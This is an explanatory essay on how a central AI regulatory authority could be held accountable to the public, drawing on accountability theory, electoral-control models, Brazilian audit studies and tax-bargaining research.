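# Holding a central AI authority accountable to the people it governs, and how that accountability decays

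## What a central AI authority is and what it means to hold it to account

A central AI authority is any single body with binding power over AI development in its territory. It could be a national regulator, a government-led project that builds the most advanced systems itself, or an international agency. Such an authority is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can judge that conduct and impose consequences. Legislators and researchers have proposed AI authorities with more power than any that now exists, so most of the evidence on whether the people governed by one could hold it accountable comes from older institutions.

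### Why some people want one centre

Much of the case for a single central authority rests on competition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes an actor as racing when its main aim in AI is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person) before anyone else. Such an actor always has a reason to reject any rule, and to avoid making any promise, that would slow it down. The paper is about states, chiefly the United States, but the same reasoning applies to firms. A company that adds three months of safety testing bears the whole delay itself, and if a rival skips the tests, the public gets an untested model anyway. If a rule binds every developer at once, a company no longer falls behind its rivals by being careful.

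A national rule does not change the AI race between states. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The dangers also cross borders, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers from training that make the model work, can run it in another country. For these reasons, some people who want a central authority want an international one.

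Central control would achieve little if nobody could check compliance, but AI is easier to police than one might expect. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that training a frontier model (one of the largest yet built) takes huge data centres and scarce chips, which inspectors can find and count. Many steps of the supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. An auditor could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the test doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. These checks assume that progress keeps depending on ever more computing power. Belfield concedes that the scheme loses much of its appeal if better algorithms cut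 the amount needed, or if developers learn to spread training over many scattered sites.

### Three forms of authority

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 US bill from Sanders and Casar, would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, which the bill would outlaw. Firms would submit plans before development and obtain approval before release, Roll Call reports. The department could also order a developer to disconnect a system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the threshold in the House version at 10²⁵ arithmetic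 operations in training, which the department's secretary would adjust every year. Some reckless violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

The bill went to committee in both chambers and has not become law. It had little chance under the outgoing Congress because a current executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release. After the November midterms, Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described the bill as gaining support among the incoming Democratic majority. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders plans to revive it in January.

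A government could instead build the strongest systems itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines an extreme version, in which the US government gathers all AGI development into one project under its direct control. Such a project could effectively ban everyone else's training runs by monopolising the computing resources that frontier training requires, so it would have little need to license rivals.

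The international form borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that projects above some threshold of capability or computing power would probably need to come under an international authority able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would certify each country's domestic regime, and a companion treaty would bar uncertified countries from importing advanced chips.

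Belfield also sketches a joint project, led by the United States with allied governments and companies, to carry out frontier training runs itself. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) tentatively argue for a similar project run by a coalition of democracies, with fixed, weighted votes and a charter that lapses after a set number of years. They worry that the first project to build AGI might come to govern the world in practice, and that a single government's project could then turn autocratic. Their deliberately crude model supposes that each national leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to seize the project. With one leader in charge, the risk is 20 per cent. If *n* leaders would all have to collude, it is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 per cent for four countries. This calculation assumes that the leaders' temptations are independent, but zero-sum politics tends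 to spread among allies, so the true figure for four countries is probably higher.

| Proposal | License | Inspect | Stop training | Own the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's department | Yes, developers and models | Yes, including data centres | Yes, by a pause and a permanent ban | No |
| Single government project | Little need to | Its own work | In effect, by holding the computing power | Yes |
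| Belfield's international agency | Certifies countries, not firms | Yes, by audits and later inspections | Indirectly, through chip imports | No |

### Bovens's test, and one decision put to it

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) follows other scholars in tracing the word "accountability" to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to give him a count of what they owned. Over the following centuries the relationship reversed almost completely, and citizens now expect those who rule them to give the account.

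Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing documents does not meet this test, because no particular forum has to examine them. Consulting the public before a decision does not meet it either, because accountability concerns past conduct. By that standard, the board of scientific experts in the Sanders and Casar bill, as its sponsors describe it, advises the department but is not a forum that could call it to account.

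Scholars disagree about how important punishment is to accountability. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, and takes Magna Carta as his model. Its clause 61 let any four of twenty-five elected barons bring a complaint to the king, backed by the barons' armed force. Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, puts the duty to give an account before the sanction. He argues that someone who acts on your behalf owes you an account even when you fully trust them and have no thought of dismissing them. The two views are closer than they look, because Waldron still lets the person being represented end the relationship after hearing the account, and Bovens asks only that consequences be possible. That possibility matters a good deal for an AI authority, because a body has little reason to explain itself well if it faces no consequences for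 explaining itself badly.

Suppose a national authority approves a model for release. Its evaluators noticed that the model was unusually good at breaking into old computer networks, but judged the developer's safeguards sufficient. Eight months later, criminals use the model to shut down several hospitals, and patients die.

The public learns within hours that the hospitals have failed. The developer may be the first to learn, from its own logs, that its model made the attack possible, and the authority probably learns next. The file on what the evaluators saw before the approval contains both trade secrets and details useful to other attackers, so the authority has defensible reasons for keeping it closed, and the families do not know that there is anything to ask about.

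A legislative committee could summon the head of the authority. A court could demand the file if the law allows the families to sue, and a public auditor could open it if the statute gives auditors access. Journalists can ask as well, but the authority may not feel obliged to reply, and Bovens's test requires that it feel obliged.

The power to punish the authority belongs to still other bodies. A president or minister could dismiss its head, the legislature could cut its budget or rewrite its mandate, and a court might annul the approval. Voters reach the authority only through the politicians who oversee it, at the next election, when many other issues are also on the ballot. Bovens allows for this kind of division. An ombudsman or audit office often has no enforcement power and relies on parliament to act on what it exposes. The arrangement works as long as each body does its part. If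 the auditor reports and the committee does nothing, the families have information but no remedy. A heavy fine on the developer would not make up for this, because it would leave the approval itself unexamined.

The other two forms make the same test harder to pass. In a government-led project, the body under suspicion built the model, approved it and keeps the logs. An international agency might answer to a council of member governments, where the families' country has one seat among many.

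### Principals, agents and what each can take

In economics and law, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who has interests of its own and better information than the principal. Waldron's example is an estate agent who arranges the purchase of a house. The buyer is entitled to ask what the agent has done and to find someone else if the answer is poor. The agent may not tell her to find out for herself, and he must explain his work in terms she can follow, as far as possible. By the same reasoning, the authority in the hospital case is responsible for making a model evaluation understandable, and the difficulty of doing so does not excuse silence.

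An old objection to treating the public as a principal comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people need a sovereign because they are too divided to act together, and that the same division leaves them unable to act together against him. Waldron answers that a people, once united under a government, may develop ways to communicate and organise that no longer depend on the ruler's will. He adds that officials can owe an account to individuals and groups as well as to the people as a whole. The families of the patients could therefore demand an account without waiting for the rest of the public to agree.

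An agent can profit from having better information. Rent is a gain that an office-holder or firm takes from its position rather than from serving the public or its customers. A licensed laboratory collects rent if it can charge more because the licence keeps newcomers out. An official collects rent by using the power to approve models to gain private favours.

Regulatory capture means that an industry steers regulation consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards itself. A single lenient approval is not enough, nor is lobbying on its own. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic circulated a draft law that would let federal authorities block dangerous models, including its own. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing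 House bill. Anthropic's draft would also override certain state laws, although the company had said in June that states should keep their authority until a strong federal law existed. A regulated firm that writes the first draft of its own regulation deserves scrutiny, but to call the result capture, one would have to show that the industry's influence repeatedly bent the rules away from what the public needed.

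Corruption usually means bribery, as when a developer pays an evaluator to approve the hospital model. Bribery is a crime, and a prosecutor who finds the payment can prove it. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig uses the term "dependence corruption" for cases where an institution comes to depend on its funders instead of the people, without anyone taking a bribe. For example, the legislators who set the authority's budget may need donations from the AI industry to win their seats, and they can accept them legally. No one asks them to treat a particular model leniently, and each of their decisions has a defensible reason.

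Waldron's work suggests why lawful dependence is harder to deal with than the bribe. He separates forensic accountability, in which a tribunal measures conduct against an established standard, from agent accountability, in which the principal chooses the grounds of judgement. A court can deal with the bribe because a rule forbids it. Lawful dependence breaks no rule, so only the principal can object to it, and the dependence weakens the principal's hold on the agent.

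### How accountability comes to run one way

Accountability in a working democracy runs both ways. Citizens answer to officials through laws and taxes, which also bind the officials, and officials answer to citizens through elections, courts and public exposure. In William's survey, accountability ran only from subjects to the king.

In the hospital case, bidirectional accountability would work roughly like this. The committee obtains the file, under secrecy where necessary, and the head of the authority explains the approval in language the members can understand. They judge her explanation inadequate. She loses her post, the authority tightens its tests, and the families learn why. Developers still have to apply for licences and face prison if they cheat.

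Suppose a few things change, all of them legal. The committee accepts a two-page summary because its senior members depend on donations from the developer's investors and would rather not press. The president regards the model as a strategic asset and wants it kept in service. The head of the authority still gives a full account of the approval, but she gives it to the president's staff in a closed meeting. They question her closely, and she knows they could dismiss her. Every part of Bovens's definition is still present, but the forum is now the president's staff instead of the committee. Developers still need their licences, and citizens still obey the law.

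Waldron finds the same structure in patrimonial monarchy, where a king treats the realm as his own property. The king's sheriff may have to explain to the king why he neglected the people's welfare, but he owes the people no such explanation. Charles I defended this view on the scaffold: "A subject and a soveraign are clean different things." The Venetian republic shows that good intentions do not make officials accountable to the people. Its officials understood government as public business, and the senate scrutinised them, yet ordinary Venetians had no active right to demand an account. The public could lack the same right under an AI authority staffed by honest people who want to protect them.

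### What is particular to AI

Most of this would also apply to a regulator of banks or medicines, but AI makes some of it worse. Belfield considers it an advantage that frontier regulation can concentrate on five to ten companies. That does help inspectors, but it also means the authority would deal with the same few firms year after year and get most of its evidence from them. He estimates that a training run that could become possible by 2030 would need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. A firm with that much at stake can afford to spend heavily to avoid a few months' delay.

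Much of the evidence has to stay secret. A test result that shows how a model helps an attacker would also teach attackers, so the forum that judges an approval may need access that the public cannot have. The models being regulated also change quickly. Belfield put GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, already twice the threshold in the 2026 House bill. By the time a committee finishes its inquiry into the hospital model, the developer may have replaced it twice, and the authority can say that its methods have since changed.

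Some decisions may also be irreversible. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no authority can recall every copy. MacAskill and Hadshar describe an extreme case in which AGI quickly leads to much stronger systems, and the project controlling them might be beyond anyone's power to check and would give power back only if it chose to. They call this speculative, and it depends on how fast and how concentrated progress is. Even milder cases are difficult for accountability as Bovens defines it, because the forum judges officials after they have acted. He notes that officials who expect hard questions later also tend to decide more carefully now. When a decision is irreversible, that expectation is the only part of accountability that can still prevent the harm, and it lasts only while officials believe that someone outside their own circle will question them.

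## How elections bind officials to voters

Voters can influence an AI authority only through the politicians who oversee it, so their control over the authority depends on their control over those politicians. Elections can provide that control in two ways. The vote works as a sanction when politicians want another term, because they then have a reason to behave well in the current one. It works as selection when voters try to elect people who would behave well even without that incentive.

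In Federalist 57, one of the newspaper essays of 1787 and 1788 that defended the draft US Constitution, James Madison wrote that a constitution should first bring to power rulers with the wisdom and virtue to pursue the common good. It should then include precautions "for keeping them virtuous whilst they continue to hold their public trust".

### The vote as a sanction

Much of the modern theory of elections as a sanction starts from Barro (1973), *The Control of Politicians*. Barro assumes that a politician serves his own interests and that office gives him chances to do so. For example, a contractor whom the government overpays can return part of the money as campaign contributions, lecture fees, business for the politician's law firm or the promise of a job. Voters can punish the politician only by refusing him another term.

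A stripped-down version of the model shows how far that weapon reaches. An official earns a salary *W* each term. He can grab a large rent *R* once, after which voters throw him out, or he can take a smaller rent *r* every term and stay. He values each term at a fraction *d* of the one before it. Grabbing brings him *W* + *R*. Staying brings him *W* + *r* now, *d*(*W* + *r*) next term, *d*²(*W* + *r*) the term after, and so on, which adds up to (*W* + *r*)/(1 − *d*). He will stay within the limit only if

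(*W* + *r*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *W* + *R*,

which rearranges to

*r* ≥ (1 − *d*)*R* − *dW*.

With *R* = 100, *W* = 10 and *d* = 0.8, the right-hand side is 20 − 8 = 12. If voters insist that the official take less than 12, he will prefer to take 100 and leave office, so even a perfectly informed and united electorate can do no better than let him take 12.

| Change to the example | Rent that voters must tolerate |
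|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| The official cares less about the future (*d* = 0.5) | 45 |
| The largest available rent rises from 100 to 1,000 | 192 |
| The salary rises from 10 to 25 | 0 |

The third row is the worrying one for AI, because a politician who can pressure the authority to approve a model can sell that favour, at a price that depends on what approval is worth to the developer. In that row, the prize grows tenfold while the salary stays the same, and the tolerable rent grows sixteenfold.

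The last row shows why Barro thought the public should pay politicians more than the minimum that would attract candidates. An official who gains little from office has little to lose by being voted out. Barro also found that long terms weaken control because they delay the punishment. If *W*, *R* and *r* are yearly rates of income, doubling the length of a term lowers *d* from 0.8 to 0.64 and raises the tolerable rent to 29.6. The formula assumes that the official would earn nothing outside office, and a well-paid job waiting in industry would raise the tolerable rent further.

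### The trouble with a last term

Suppose the law allows only two terms. In the second, the official has no election to fear and takes 100. Barro thought that voters could still control the official in his first term, and the arithmetic seems to support this. An official who takes 12 in the first term and 100 in the second gets 22 + 0.8 × 110 = 110, the same as he would get by taking 100 in the first term.

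Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, pointed out that voters have no reason to keep their side of this bargain. They know that the incumbent will take 100 if they re-elect him, so they would rather have a newcomer who still faces re-election. The incumbent can foresee this, so he has nothing to lose in his first term either and takes 100 immediately. With a limit of three or four terms, the same reasoning applies to every term, working back from the last.

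Political parties may prevent this in practice. Barro suggested that a party could reward a departing official with another post if he behaved well to the end, or that the state could make his pension depend on it. Ferejohn assumed an endless series of elections, and suggested thinking of the competitors as parties that outlive their leaders and discipline them internally. MacAskill and Hadshar propose a government AI project whose charter lapses on a fixed date, and the problem could still arise there if the people running the project have no later career to protect.

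### When voters see only results

Unlike the voters in Barro's model, who know exactly what the official has done, those in Ferejohn's see only the outcome, which depends on the official's effort multiplied by circumstances that he alone observes. They reelect him if the outcome meets a threshold they set. When circumstances are favorable, he does just enough to meet it. When they are bad enough, he makes no effort, because meeting it would take more effort than the office is worth to him. Voters therefore get an official who often gives up if they set the threshold too high, and one who makes little effort if they set it too low. The more he knows that they don't, the more rent he can keep, and an AI authority one step removed from voters is even harder to observe.

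Ferejohn concluded that voters should apply the same standard for re-election every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a mistake in his proof. The prospect of leniency later makes office more valuable now, so voters get more effort early on if they lower the standard for officials in later periods. In a simple case they solve fully, the chance of re-election starts at 50 per cent and rises towards about 68 per cent. Re-election rates can therefore rise even when voters are holding officials to account as well as they can.

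Disagreement among voters does more damage to electoral control. If each group rewards the official only for what it receives, he can play the groups off against one another and serve only enough of them to win. Ferejohn found that this vastly reduces voters' control unless they agree to judge by a common measure of how the whole country is doing. Such measures exist for the economy, although people argue about them. Government oversight of AI has no accepted equivalent, and an official could offer one region data-centre jobs and another a promise of caution.

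### The vote as selection

*Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 2012, first published in 1999) defines accountability more loosely than Bovens does, leaving out the duty to explain. Fearon doubted that voters mainly use elections to punish. Voters see so little of what politicians do, and find it so hard to tell whether it served the public, that they may do better to look for a good type of person and trust her.

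Selection changes the last-term problem because officials who win re-election are more likely to be honest than newcomers. Suppose half of all new officials are honest by nature, and three in five of the dishonest ones restrain themselves in the first term to win a second. Voters catch and remove the rest. The honest share of those re-elected is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent among newcomers. This gives voters some reason to re-elect an incumbent even for a last term, although a newcomer with an election ahead still has a stronger motive to behave.

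In the same example, the two uses of the vote are in tension. If every dishonest official restrained himself in the first term, discipline would be perfect, but voters would learn nothing about who was honest. Of the officials they re-elected to a final term, 50 per cent would still be dishonest.

Voters who look ahead choose whichever candidate they expect to govern better, so they may not carry out a threat to punish an incumbent's past behaviour (Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu, 2018). This conflict between choosing well and punishing disappears if politicians differ in whether temptation affects them at all. Bad behaviour then reveals that a politician is susceptible to temptation, so voting him out both punishes him and keeps a susceptible politician out of office.

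Officials' desire to convince voters that they are good officials can distort their decisions. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, argue that re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials but may also lead them to pander and to give too little weight to the welfare of minorities. They therefore ask which decisions belong with the public, which with politicians, and which with officials whom nobody can vote out. Using a model where politicians know more than voters about whether a policy works, Smart and Sturm (2013) show that term limits can benefit voters even though elections discipline politicians. An AI authority fits that description fairly well. For example, a president who knows that a popular AI model is dangerous may leave it in service until after the election.

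In his 2006 book on these models, Timothy Besley concluded that elections are "highly imperfect" and have "incomplete ability to discipline and select incumbents" (quoted in Maloy 2015, *Intermediate Conditions of Democratic Accountability*).

### Evidence from Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began picking municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each town, and the government then sent a summary of their findings to the press and posted it online. In São Francisco do Conde, in the state of Bahia, auditors found that the municipality had paid a firm with no construction experience R$5 million for nine kilometres of road that should have cost about R$1 million. The firm had given the mayor and his family an apartment worth R$600,000.

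Because the lottery decided when each town was audited, *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) could study the audits almost as an experiment. It covered 373 first-term mayors eligible to run again in October 2004. Auditors had reported on 205 of them before the election and did not reach the other 168 until afterwards.

On average, publication made no clear difference. Mayors in the first group were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win again, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Ferraz and Finan found an effect only when they took account of how many corruption violations each report contained, such as rigged procurement, diverted funds or inflated invoices. Publication cut a mayor's chance of re-election, from a base of roughly 40 per cent, by 7 points when the report contained two violations and by almost 14 when it contained three. In towns with one local radio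 station, publishing a report with two violations cut the mayor's chance by 11 points, while a clean report in a town with local radio raised it by 17.

Most voters had apparently assumed some theft, and they punished only mayors who turned out to be worse than the typical mayor. The electorate in the sanction model behaves similarly, tolerating 12 and punishing 13, but in Brazil low expectations rather than calculation seem to have set the limit.

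The lottery randomised when towns were audited, but not how corrupt they were or whether they had a radio station, so towns that differed in these respects may also have differed in others. Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences in education, urbanisation and political competition, among other things, and their estimates held. They had no direct evidence that voters had learned what was in the reports, only newspaper stories. In one, from the town of Viçosa, the challenger handed out pamphlets about the audit and showed it on a large screen downtown. The mayor, who lost by 200 votes, blamed the auditors.

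A second study examines the behaviour of mayors rather than voters. Brazilian mayors may serve only two consecutive terms, so those in their second cannot run for immediate re-election. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent fewer resources than those who could not.

The simple model predicts a much bigger gap of 88 per cent, from 100 down to 12. It leaves out courts, party careers and ordinary decency, which probably restrain second-term mayors too. The comparison is also imperfect because every second-term mayor has already won twice. If voters are good at selection, these mayors should be more honest than average, and 27 per cent understates the effect of facing an election. But if mayors learn how to steal through experience, the figure overstates that effect.

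Ferraz and Finan also report that the gap was wider where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish. This may seem surprising, since voters need information to punish a mayor. A possible explanation is that a watchful press and working courts restrain every mayor, including those in their last term, so the prospect of re-election makes less difference.

### Trials of informing voters

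If exposure works, charities and aid agencies could strengthen democracy by telling people how their politicians have performed. Several had tried this, but the published studies had conflicting results, in part because each measured something different and null results often went unpublished. To address both problems, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues planned Metaketa I, a set of seven randomised trials in six countries, described in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019). The trials shared a common design, with independent teams in charge, and the combined analysis was registered in advance. In Uganda, for example, voters received text messages about the quality of their district and sub-county governments.

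Dunning and colleagues found no evidence overall that typical non-partisan information campaigns change how people vote. Exploratory analyses suggested that information might have more effect under some conditions, for instance when it is local, concerns a named politician and is new to voters. These subgroup findings are weak evidence, though, and the null result comes from a stronger design than most of the studies it contradicts.

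The conflict with Brazil is smaller than it appears, because the average effect there was also close to zero. The information also spread differently. A leaflet or text message reaches people one at a time, from an organisation with no stake in the result. In Brazil the findings came from official auditors, radio hosts discussed them, and opposition candidates had an incentive to repeat them until election day. A report on a failed model approval might need similar publicity. If an AI authority publishes it on a website and no party or broadcaster takes it up, the Metaketa result is the better guide to its effect.

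### How much voters can know

Stephanopoulos's *Discounting Accountability* gives four conditions for voting on an official's record. Voters must know about the record, judge it, decide who is responsible for it, and vote on that basis. In the hospital case from the previous section, they would have to learn that the authority had approved the model and decide that the approval was a mistake. They would then have to blame the president who oversaw the authority, as well as the criminals and the developer, and let this outweigh taxes, abortion and party loyalty. If half the electorate met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one voter in sixteen would meet all four.

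His survey of American research suggests that even half is often too high an estimate. Most people cannot name a bill that their representative in Congress has supported or opposed in recent years, and only about half know which party has the majority there. Voters readily judge politicians, but they rate their own party's more favourably than the other's. They also credit their own party for good times and blame the other for bad ones.

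The US Supreme Court has held that a president who can dismiss the head of an agency is more accountable to voters for what the agency does. Supporters of close presidential control over an AI authority could use the same reasoning. Stephanopoulos disputes the Court's view and finds that the effect on voters is small. People do attribute more responsibility to the president when they learn from the news how much influence she has over an agency, but many voters never see such reports, and many who do will vote for other reasons.

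The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters who judge a government by its results tend to look mainly at the last stretch before the election, and governments can often do very little about conditions over so short a period. Some officials therefore lose office through bad luck. This is unfair, and it also weakens the sanction, because an official who may lose whatever he does has less reason to hold back. Suppose a quarter of well-behaved incumbents lose anyway, for example because of a recession. The expected value of the next term falls by a quarter, so *d* effectively drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and the rent that voters must tolerate rises from 12 to 34.

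American incumbents usually win re-election. Straw (2008), in *The Role of Electoral Accountability in the Madisonian Machine*, notes that 95 per cent of House members who ran in the 2006 general election kept their seats, although only 16 per cent of poll respondents that October thought most members deserved to. He blames the size of the constituencies. Congress fixed the House at 435 seats in 1929, and by the 2000 census Montana's single member represented 905,316 people, compared with about 94,000 per member in the British House of Commons.

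The two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because people may dislike Congress and still like their own member. Also, in Barro's model, voters return every incumbent who can seek another term, because each one is careful to stay just inside the limit. A high re-election rate could therefore mean that the threat works perfectly or that there is no threat, and we can tell which only by looking at how officials behave.

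The 27 per cent gap among Brazilian mayors seems to me the best answer to the sceptics. Their evidence is mostly about what voters know, but the mayors behaved better when they faced another election, even where information was scarce. A politician cannot be sure which of his decisions will become a scandal, so he has to be careful with more of them than voters will ever hear about. A few informed voters can also decide a close race. One voter in sixteen is about 6 per cent of the electorate, and if all of them switched from the incumbent to his main rival, they would overturn a lead of up to 12 points. Fewer would actually switch, since some already oppose him.

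Maloy argues that the conditions for accountability depend partly on rules that legislatures can change. He sorts these conditions into information, incentives, procedures and norms. Voters need accurate information, politicians must care about keeping office, incumbents must not be able to rig districts or funding, and voters need some shared idea of what deserves punishment. Ordinary laws on parties, campaigns and election administration can improve several of these conditions without a new constitution. That is a reason to repair elections, but it gives little reassurance about a decision as technical as approving a model, where voters are likely to have poor information and weak shared standards.

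### Living under the same laws

Laws and taxes make citizens answerable to officials, but they can also protect citizens if officials are subject to them too. In Federalist 57, Madison argued that members of the House could make no law that would not have its "full operation on themselves and their friends", and he considered this one of the strongest bonds between rulers and people. This bond doesn't depend on anyone monitoring lawmakers, because they avoid harmful laws that would also harm themselves.

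Barro's model contains a small version of the same idea. His politician has the same tastes as everyone else and pays an equal share of the taxes that fund his own excesses. But with a million taxpayers, he pays only a millionth of the cost of any waste and ignores it, so shared taxes alone do little to restrain an official in a large country. Laws can restrain him more when he bears their full effects himself. His risk of going to prison, or of being in a hospital when its computers fail, is no smaller because other people face it too.

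The base calculation can take this in. Suppose that a fraction *s* of whatever an official takes comes back to him as harm that he shares with the public. Each unit of rent is then worth only 1 − *s* to him, while his salary keeps its full value, and the condition becomes

*r* ≥ (1 − *d*)*R* − *dW*/(1 − *s*).

The rent that voters must tolerate falls from 12 to 4 if *s* is one half, but stays at 12 if *s* is one millionth. An official who lives with the consequences of his decisions needs less watching, which is useful when voters can see so little.

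A law can openly remove the bond between officials and voters by exempting the government. It might require every private developer to obtain a licence and admit inspectors but excuse the government's own systems. The officials who wrote it would have no experience of its burdens and no protection from its safeguards. In a project that builds the strongest models itself, this could happen without a special clause, because the project would be the only body doing the work the rules were meant to control. Madison expected the public not to tolerate laws that did not bind the legislature, but the public can object only to laws it knows about.

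Secrecy can keep voters from knowing how the rules are applied. An authority might apply the published rules to everyone except a few favoured systems and record the exceptions in a classified annex. The officials would still appear to live under the same law as everyone else, and voters could not object at the next election to exemptions they didn't know about.

Wealth weakens the tie between officials and voters, even when both live under the same law. A minister who can pay for private doctors and a security firm is subject to the same AI rules as the patients in the hospital case, but a careless approval is much less likely to hurt him. The threat of losing office also has less effect on him, because he may hardly notice losing his salary. If he places no value on the salary, *W* is zero, and the rent that voters must tolerate rises from 12 to 20.

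## Why governments depend on the people they govern, and how AI could change that

Rulers who never faced an election have still had to make concessions to their subjects, because they had no one else to pay taxes, do the work, serve in the army and carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments roughly in line with what people want. Its title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that people do in each. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

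### What people can withhold

Social scientists have long argued that rulers are more responsive to people they need. Charles Tilly argued that European states became more inclusive largely because they relied on their populations for money, labour and military service. As wars grew more expensive, income from land and the sale of offices no longer covered the cost, so rulers had to tax more of their subjects, who resisted until they got something in return. Margaret Levi pointed out that even tax collection relies on most people paying voluntarily, because a government cannot constantly force everyone to pay.

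A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools and run reliable courts. The autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and within two generations both countries became democracies. Kulveit and colleagues see the need for skilled workers as one reason for this change.

Orders also have to pass through officials, police officers and soldiers, who can question, delay or refuse them. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

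These forms of leverage are cruder than accountability in Bovens's sense, because soldiers who mutiny and taxpayers who refuse to pay impose consequences without first hearing an explanation. But formal accountability depends on this leverage. A court can annul an AI authority's decision, but the judgment has little effect if officials ignore it and nobody will enforce it against them.

### The bargain over taxes

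*A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) starts from the rise of parliaments in Western Europe and models the bargain between a government that wants revenue and the people it hopes to tax. A ruler may do better by letting taxpayers influence policy, because they then pay more willingly.

Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year, 60 of it from taxes on wages. Workers want an elected council to review his spending, which would cost him 20 a year. If he refuses, they hide income and go on strike, and he loses half of the wage taxes, or 30. He grants the council because 20 is less than 30. Now suppose he depends less on workers, and wage taxes bring in only 30. The same resistance would cost him 15, so he refuses, even though the workers want the council just as much.

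If a ruler gets revenue *w* from wages, of which workers can withhold a share *h*, he will make a concession that costs *c* when the revenue they can withhold is greater than that cost, or *hw* > *c*. For example, if *h* is one half and *c* is 20, he concedes as long as *w* is more than 40.

| Situation | Loss from resistance | Cost of the council | Does the ruler give way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages supply 60, workers can withhold half | 30 | 20 | Yes |
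| Wages supply 30, workers can withhold half | 15 | 20 | No |
| Wages supply 30, workers can withhold 70 per cent | 21 | 20 | Yes |
| Wages supply 60, workers can withhold 30 per cent | 18 | 20 | No |

The third row reflects one of Bates and Lien's main claims, that people get better terms when they can easily move their assets out of the ruler's reach. The bargain therefore favours groups such as merchants, who can send money abroad, over groups such as farmers, who can't move their fields. Bates and Lien thought their model explained "both the origins and the limitations of political democracy". The fourth row shows how AI could weaken workers even while they still pay most of the taxes. If surveillance makes it harder to hide income or organise a strike, they have less leverage.

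A government that no longer needs its workers still needs someone to fund it. Suppose AI companies supply 70% of its revenue and can credibly threaten to move half their business abroad. The government could then lose 35% of its revenue, so it would have good reason to offer them concessions. Lenient treatment by the national AI authority would cost it little money. Data centres are hard to move, so the real threat might be smaller, but the government would still depend on the companies that the authority regulates.

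### Two experiments on taxes and political demands

Historical evidence cannot easily show whether taxation makes people demand a say in government, because governments choose whom to tax. In 2016 a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo randomly chose which of the 356 neighbourhoods in the city of Kananga to send tax collectors to. The collectors went door to door, registering property owners and asking them to pay the property tax. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, found that 11.6 per cent of owners paid in the neighbourhoods with collectors, compared with 0.1 per cent in the others.

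Residents of both groups could attend town hall meetings with officials or leave an anonymous evaluation of the government in a box downtown. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and time. Participation was about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, higher where collectors had called, which implies a rise from roughly 16 to 21 per cent. Weigel measured this an average of eight months after the visits and saw no sign that the effect was fading.

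Most comments at the meetings proposed some kind of deal. "Erosion threatens our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing," one person said, "so why should we pay?" People who had registered but not paid were especially likely to take part, which fits the bargaining theory because they still had money to withhold. Some people who had already paid also took part, which bargaining alone doesn't explain. Weigel thinks the campaign may also have convinced residents that the government had enough money and competence to be worth lobbying.

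The experiment measured what citizens demanded but not whether the government met any of those demands. The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) reports that 75 per cent of those at the meetings were men, and notes that people may react less to taxes hidden in the prices of goods. The circumstances were also the reverse of the AI case. Kananga's residents had barely paid formal taxes before, whereas governments in rich countries would stop needing taxes that their citizens have paid for generations.

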